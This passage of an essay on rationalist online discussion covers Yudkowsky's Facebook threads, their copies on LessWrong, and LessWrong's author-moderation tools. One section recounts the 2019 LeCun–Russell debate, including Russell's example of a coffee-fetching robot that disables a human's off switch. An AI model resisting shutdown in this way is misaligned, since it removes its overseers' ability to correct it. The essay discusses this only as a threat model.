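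This defence of Facebook only partly fits Yudkowsky's page, since he had hundreds of regular readers. Mowshowitz's rule would have put his AlphaGo essays on a blog, and *On Social Spaces* presumably implies the same. The idea of Facebook as a place for unfinished thoughts fits his page better, because in 2013 he had considered using it for first drafts.

### Separate spaces and a shared culture

Raemon and others planned LessWrong 2.0 partly as an "archipelago" of separate spaces where authors could set their own rules. One commenter thought Facebook had "pretty much solved" this already, except that its archive was poor and some prominent rationalists refused to use it. The commenter expected more nitpicking on LessWrong and felt the new site suited its organisers' tastes better than those of a large and varied community.

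One participant denied that Facebook had produced an archipelago. An archipelago required people to surround themselves with like-minded company and then use that selection to enforce norms that would be impossible elsewhere, and few Facebook users took the second step. Most complained half-heartedly about behaviour they disliked, without stating any rules or removing anybody. Their mothers and college friends, who had quite different ideas of good manners, were in the same threads as the rationalists. Good ideas on one page also had no way to reach a central conversation that everybody could follow. Another participant argued that Facebook gave the rationalists so few ways to shape how people behaved that they could never have formed their culture there, though they might preserve it.

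By this definition, Yudkowsky's wall is closer than most to being an island in an archipelago because he removed people, but it lacked the link to a central conversation. The claim about culture fits the history, because Overcoming Bias and LessWrong came first and the people who came from them to Facebook already knew how to argue in that style. But the rationalists never tried to start on Facebook, so the history can't show whether the claim is true.

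Blocking also had effects beyond the blocker's own page, so an author could not use it to set rules for that page alone. *Don’t Use Facebook Blocking* explains that a blocked user could not see the blocker's comments anywhere on Facebook, or other people's replies to them. If someone who had blocked many people commented on a popular community thread on somebody else's wall, everyone they had blocked could not see the discussion under that comment.

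### The thread about academia

One of the fullest surviving Facebook discussions involving Yudkowsky is *intellectual progress inside and outside academia*, which a LessWrong user copied to the forum in 2017. It began when Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, asked Yudkowsky why outsiders had made certain advances that academics had failed to make or even recognise. His examples were Bitcoin and two theories of rational choice, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Dai's own updateless decision theory.

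Yudkowsky answered that universities reward things other than knowledge, and that researchers who ignored those rewards would lead miserable lives and be ignored. He cited a paper on interrupting AI systems safely, which Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had co-written. Yudkowsky thought it was much worse than Armstrong's other work because getting into a mainstream venue had meant leaving out the caveats. Yudkowsky also claimed that real progress needs four layers of conversation and that journals provide only three. He referred people to "that thing I wrote on FB somewhere" for the argument, without linking to the post.

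The others soon gave counterexamples. Wei Dai named complexity theory, zero-knowledge proofs and public-key cryptography. Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had invented public-key cryptography first. Wei Dai replied that academics had reinvented it about four years later with far fewer resources, and Yuan accepted the point. Yudkowsky then argued that academia had declined since the 1940s and that its members were now "only slightly less likely to sprout wings" than to solve real alignment problems.

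Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, doubted that researchers in the 1940s had been any better at such work. He said that Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two pioneers of computing, had known enough to think seriously about alignment, but neither they nor anyone else seemed to have done so in the next two decades. Physicists, he added, had taken about 50 years to take one strange implication of quantum mechanics seriously. He suggested that perhaps scientists have always been bad at conceptual problems, and that these problems matter unusually much in AI. Wei Dai thought a version of this explanation fit the facts better than any other he had seen. Yudkowsky did not respond to Bensinger's historical examples in the copied text.

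Armstrong defended his paper, though he called its mathematics "fun but ultimately pointless". He said that writing it had taught him to build models that machine-learning researchers liked, and that once they accepted an easy version of the problem, he could present harder ones as extensions of it. Bensinger worried that researchers would meanwhile learn the wrong lesson from papers whose real purpose was hidden. Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, said his dealings with academia had been pleasant. He thought academics ignored the new decision theories because their supporters had explained them badly. Yudkowsky compared Slepnev to a believer who would count nothing God did as evidence against God's goodness, and asked what academia would have to do before Slepnev gave up on it.

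This discussion was better than Achmiz's description suggests. People conceded points, and a MIRI employee openly contradicted Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. But Yudkowsky made sweeping claims with little evidence, and he answered Slepnev's disagreement with a jibe. One of the most useful objections came only after the text reached LessWrong, where Vanessa Kowalski commented that the participants had treated all disciplines alike, even though mathematics and physics had an impressive record and no obvious recent decline. Yuan had raised a similar doubt on Facebook, but the conversation mostly moved on. Another LessWrong reader decided not to write a full response because they had no faith that anyone from the original conversation would see it.

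The copy is incomplete because some commenters did not want their replies made public, and the LessWrong user left out their threads. People probably selected the other surviving discussions too, since they tend to copy the threads they think worth keeping. Those threads are likely to be better than average, while a critic like Achmiz may remember the worst. Comments Yudkowsky deleted are missing from any copy made afterwards, and without them nobody can check how often he removed abuse and how often he removed a good objection.

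## Copying the posts to LessWrong and the attempt to bring him back

Writers reposted their own Facebook essays on other sites, readers copied out discussions with or without everyone's permission, and at least one blogger wrote software to collect comments automatically. The LessWrong 2.0 team cared most about Yudkowsky's own essays, and he was willing to repost them only if he could delete comments on LessWrong as he did on Facebook.

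### Essays that Yudkowsky reposted himself

At least three of the essays Yudkowsky put on LessWrong in 2018 open with a note that he had cross-posted them from Facebook. riceissa's list gives the dates of the copies: 7 April for *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*, 29 May for *Meta-Honesty* and 16 November for *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?*. The April essay mentions Doug Jones's election to the US Senate in December 2017, so it was at most four months old when he copied it. A commenter noticed that the November essay had been on Facebook for more than a year before he copied it.

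Yudkowsky's April essay starts with mathematics, where a step in a proof is locally valid if it never leads from a true statement to a false one, whatever the final conclusion. The step from x = y to 2x = 2y is valid. The step from xy = xz to y = z is not, because x could be 0 while y is 4 and z is 17. People who can judge single steps may accept a surprising theorem because they trust the steps more than their first impression of the result.

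Outside mathematics, people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. Yudkowsky's example is someone who cites one very hot day as evidence of global warming. One listener who believes in global warming excuses the argument because the day was part of a real trend. Another remembers scoffing at people who cite one very cold day against it, and so rejects the argument. Yudkowsky would pay at least 5% more for a used car from the second listener, whose merit is treating the two arguments alike, although a hot day is slight evidence for warming and a cold day is slight evidence against it.

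He then turns to law, which he thinks both enforces part of morality and lets people with different values cooperate. Suppose two people each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim nothing. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so mutual cheating is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone. If each gives up 0.1 to have cooperation enforced, each ends up with 2.9 instead of 2.

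The arrangement lasts only while both sides believe the rules apply to everyone. If the law punishes one side's cheating and overlooks the other's, the first side has good reason to abandon it. Yudkowsky applied this to Democrats who feared losing the Senate if they disciplined their own members for sexual misconduct and Republicans did not. He thought a person could coherently call such behaviour wrong in anyone and still refuse to punish their own side until the other side punished its own, but he warned against assuming the other side would not cooperate.

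Two superintelligences might negotiate complicated agreements and check that both kept them, but people need rules that feel simple, and they need to be willing to apply those rules against their friends. Yudkowsky saw a bad sign in a prospective juror who claimed they could be fair to one side but not the other. He thought many people learn to reason well by extending this sense of law to arguments, so that they treat a fallacy as an offence even when an ally commits it.

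He admitted that the parallel is imperfect, since a mind alone in the universe would still need valid reasoning but would have nobody to cooperate with. He offered little evidence that people are losing their sense of impartial law, relying on a science fiction novel from 1962, a story about a Chinese general that he could not find again, and his impression of social media. But his argument for judging steps separately from conclusions does not depend on such a decline.

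The other two essays also concern habits of thought and speech. *Meta-Honesty* starts from the problem that never saying anything false takes more verbal skill and more tolerant company than many people have. In the essay on clickbait, Yudkowsky suspects that online competition selects so strongly for appealing ideas that it damages ways of thinking people learn from their culture. A LessWrong reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the internet lets people publish opinions that editors would once have filtered out.

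None of these reposts included the Facebook comments, so LessWrong readers had to start the discussion again without the objections Yudkowsky had already answered or deleted on his wall. He also cut a passage from the clickbait essay, on why culture would be a small part of building a general AI, and put it in a comment. He left in a reference to something he had seen on his feed "yesterday", though he had seen it more than a year earlier.

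### A debate that Ben Pace copied

In the autumn of 2019, a post by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, started a debate about whether advanced AI would try to take control. Yudkowsky took no part, but the subject was central to his work. Ben Pace, one of LessWrong's administrators, copied the thread to the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical work, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The Next Web had also covered the debate by 10 October, in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019).

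Pace corrected typos, tidied the layout and offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted, but he did not mention asking them first. The LessWrong user who copied the thread about academia had been more cautious.

LeCun had linked to an article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter replied with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market would make less if someone turned it off.

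Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, reduced this to a small mathematical example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off first, with probability p, but the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves the human alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. Its best policy is therefore to press the button, however small p is, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

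Zador replied that attacking people would be risky, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In Russell's example, pressing the button would then have its own probability of failure, q, and the robot would press it only if q was less than p. Russell complained that Zador had changed the problem. Russell had shown that a dangerous motive can arise without anyone building in a drive to dominate, which was the point in dispute. Zador was right that the example does not establish how often that motive would prevail in the real world.

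LeCun instead replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. He said they could change the goal if something went wrong, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped maximising the time people spent on the site. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. He thought designers could never list every safeguard in advance. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people value and to avoid interfering with anything whose value was unclear.

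Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that they disagreed because LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take that risk with humanity's survival. In reply to LeCun's point about correction, Bengio said that mistakes in setting goals had usually done limited, local damage, but that as companies and machines became more powerful, the damage would grow and leave less time to respond.

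By the end, LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of a goal and that people must be able to change it. He still doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He said they were arguing about "the sex of angels" because no AI system at the time was autonomous. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so this is no longer a good reason to postpone the question. Bengio's point about the time available for correction is the strongest in the thread, and LeCun never really answered it.

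One reader of the copy called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have come across this one otherwise. Copying made the debate easier to find but not easier to follow. At one point LeCun could not tell whether Russell was answering him or Zador, and readers of the copy have no better way to tell, because it lacks times and reply links.

### Comments that software collected

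Jeff Kaufman began using a program to fetch Facebook comments and display them under his own blog posts because cross-posting had split the discussion between sites. In *External Comment Integration* (2011), he wrote that he wanted people to be able to read the comments without logging in to Facebook.

The commenters had not always expected this. As Google began reading text loaded with JavaScript, searches for people's names turned up what they had written on Facebook. Kaufman had always been willing to remove comments or shorten names on request, and after complaints he made first names the default, as he explained in *Comments Are Now First Names* (2014). For people who opted out, the blog later showed a short notice in place of the comment, so readers could see that something was missing.

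The program also broke about a year after its last repair, according to *Comments are back!* (2019), and Facebook comments now took weeks to appear. Five years later Kaufman wrote another version, described in *Exporting Facebook Comments, Again* (2024), but it did not record when a comment was posted or link to the original, which makes it hard to check a copy or place a reply in the order of events. His copies of Google Plus comments did survive after Google closed that network. There is no sign that anyone ran a similar program on Yudkowsky's page.

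### The moderation tools of February 2018

The LessWrong team tried to offer Yudkowsky some of the control he had on Facebook. Oliver Habryka, who led the team, announced the new powers in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. Users with at least 100 karma could moderate comments on their personal blog posts, which the site did not promote to its front page. Those with at least 2,000 could moderate comments on their front-page posts as well.

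The higher threshold was a compromise. The team thought that the front page should reflect the whole community, but that promotion would feel like a punishment if the author lost control of the discussion.

An author first had to choose one of three moderation styles, and could add more specific rules, which commenters would see as they wrote:

- **Easy Going:** the author deletes only obvious spam and trolling.
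- **Norm Enforcing:** the author tries to enforce particular rules.
- **Reign of Terror:** the author deletes anything they judge annoying or counterproductive.

Authors could delete a comment and leave a public notice, or delete it and all the replies beneath it without a trace. They could also ban a user from one of their own posts or from all of them. When an author deleted a comment, the person who wrote it received the text in a private message.

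One critic called the debate pointless, saying the team had already decided to cater to Yudkowsky. The critic wrote that Yudkowsky had made traceless deletion and the power to block commenters a condition of taking part, and that the 2,000-karma threshold included him but excluded most other front-page authors. The critic thought Yudkowsky's writing was probably worth the concessions, but that nobody should present them as a matter of principle.

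Habryka largely confirmed the part about Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was happy to cross-post only if he could delete things, and Habryka wrote that this was "definitely a big consideration". But even before the team first spoke to Yudkowsky about the new site, Habryka had wanted authors to moderate their own pages. Yudkowsky had asked for traceless deletion, but not for control over front-page posts. Habryka doubted that the team would have built deletion in that form without him. Habryka had also considered traceless deletion as a way to deal with people like one repeat offender, who had left more than 100 comments on a single post.

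The plan for author moderation predates the bargain, since Habryka described it when he announced LessWrong 2.0. But Yudkowsky had much more influence on the most contested feature.

Said Achmiz, the critic of Facebook discussion, objected most to deletion that left no public trace. He said the site should at least keep a public log of all deletions and bans, and pointed out that Scott Alexander kept a public register of bans on Slate Star Codex despite moderating it strictly. Some worried that a log would help banned users evade their bans, or that few readers would look at it. Habryka liked the idea and compared it to keeping financial accounts, which people can check if they suspect a problem.

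The team built the log. Years later, a user noticed that it showed only ten deleted comments and was missing some old bans. An administrator explained that a redesign had accidentally removed the buttons for loading more. For a time, a reader who suspected an author of hiding criticism would have found little evidence in the log.

### Whether the tools brought him back

The bargain seemed to work at first, though the tools may have made less difference than the timing suggests. All ten of Yudkowsky's 2018 posts on riceissa's list, including the three marked as copies from Facebook, came after the tools were available, but he had already posted seven times in the autumn of 2017 without them.

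Wei Dai, who had started the Facebook thread about academia, later asked him to reconsider Yudkowsky's original request in light of the site's experience. Yudkowsky replied that the moderation options had not attracted him back as he had hoped, and that even Twitter felt better. He said that people on LessWrong put more effort into more complicated misreadings of his posts, and that other readers visibly upvoted them. The last time he had wanted to post there, he would have done so only with comments turned off completely. His reply most likely dates from late 2025, since another reply in the discussion used an AI model that Google released that November.

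Yudkowsky had asked for the power to delete comments and had it, but he had not been deleting the ones he complained about. He expected readers to side with the commenters, and he did not want to waste the work of people who thought they were being conscientious.

One reader guessed that many of the comments Yudkowsky would call misreadings were reasonable questions, and named two exchanges in which he seemed to have misunderstood his critics at least as badly as they misunderstood him. Habryka, an administrator who wanted Yudkowsky back, agreed about one exchange but thought the critic in the other had been obtuse. An author's feeling of being misread is therefore a poor guide to which comments deserve deletion.

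Yudkowsky's posting record is more favourable than his verdict. His list of LessWrong posts has three from 2024, eight from 2025 and, by early May, two from 2026. Three of the 2025 posts had co-authors, and another was a copy of something he had written on X. Both 2026 posts had open comment sections and drew 94 comments each, and one of them, "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction", scored 672 points. He was again publishing long essays on LessWrong, sometimes still copied from a social network, but by his own account the tools were not the reason.

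### The dispute over author moderation

Yudkowsky also told Wei Dai that people could now decide the question without him. This removed one reason for keeping the system, but Habryka had others, and the argument continued.

Wei Dai had objected after an author banned him from commenting on their posts. He argued that an author in a dispute is as likely to be biased as the critic, yet gets to act as judge. He did not mind neutral moderators removing people. He added that administrators would tend to underrate the harm, because authors almost never ban them. His best argument was that readers can already vote bad comments down, so an author's power matters most when the author removes criticism that readers approve of, which is also when a self-interested decision is hardest to trust.

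Later, under the 2018 announcement, an administrator replied that a banned critic could still write a separate post, which might do more to correct the record than a comment. A commenter answered that this still discouraged criticism and made it harder to find. Ban evasion aside, the commenter has a point, since few people will write a post to correct one error.

Habryka mainly argued that some people cannot deal with each other productively, even if both are valuable to the site, and that moderators cannot keep track of every such pair. He added that people often do not want to explain their reasons to moderators. Without author bans, he expected the administrators to ban more people from the whole site. He considered control over one's own page normal on the modern internet and said that he would not want to post on LessWrong without it. Another user thought the confusion arose because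 LessWrong had given authors the powers of bloggers on a site that still looked and worked like a forum.

The case of Achmiz supports parts of both arguments. Habryka banned him from the whole site in 2025, after years of disputes about how he questioned authors. Achmiz denied that any top author had cited him as a reason for not posting. Habryka then found an old comment in which one author had told Achmiz that an essay was not on LessWrong because there was then no way to keep him out of the discussion. Achmiz accepted that example but disputed others, and said the site could have given readers a good way to ignore him instead.

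Denying authors control did real harm in the case of that essay. But by then authors had been able to ban commenters for years, and more of them had banned Achmiz than any other commenter. The administrators still banned him from the whole site. Habryka could answer that authors had used the tools too little because each ban provoked protests. Even so, his argument requires author bans to be a better substitute for site-wide bans than they were.

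Habryka also rejected ignore lists. He feared that people would stop reading a shared conversation and repeat what others had said, as they do on Twitter. Achmiz pointed out that LessWrong groups replies into threads, so a reader could skip one person's thread and still follow the rest.

Wei Dai suggested letting authors propose bans that would take effect only if a site moderator found a breach of the rules. This would deal with the bias, but it would not help an author who could not bear to argue with someone. Habryka preferred a review after the fact, with some form of appeal, though he thought it would be hard to run. LessWrong users were still arguing about Achmiz's ban on 30 May 2026, when another post about it appeared.
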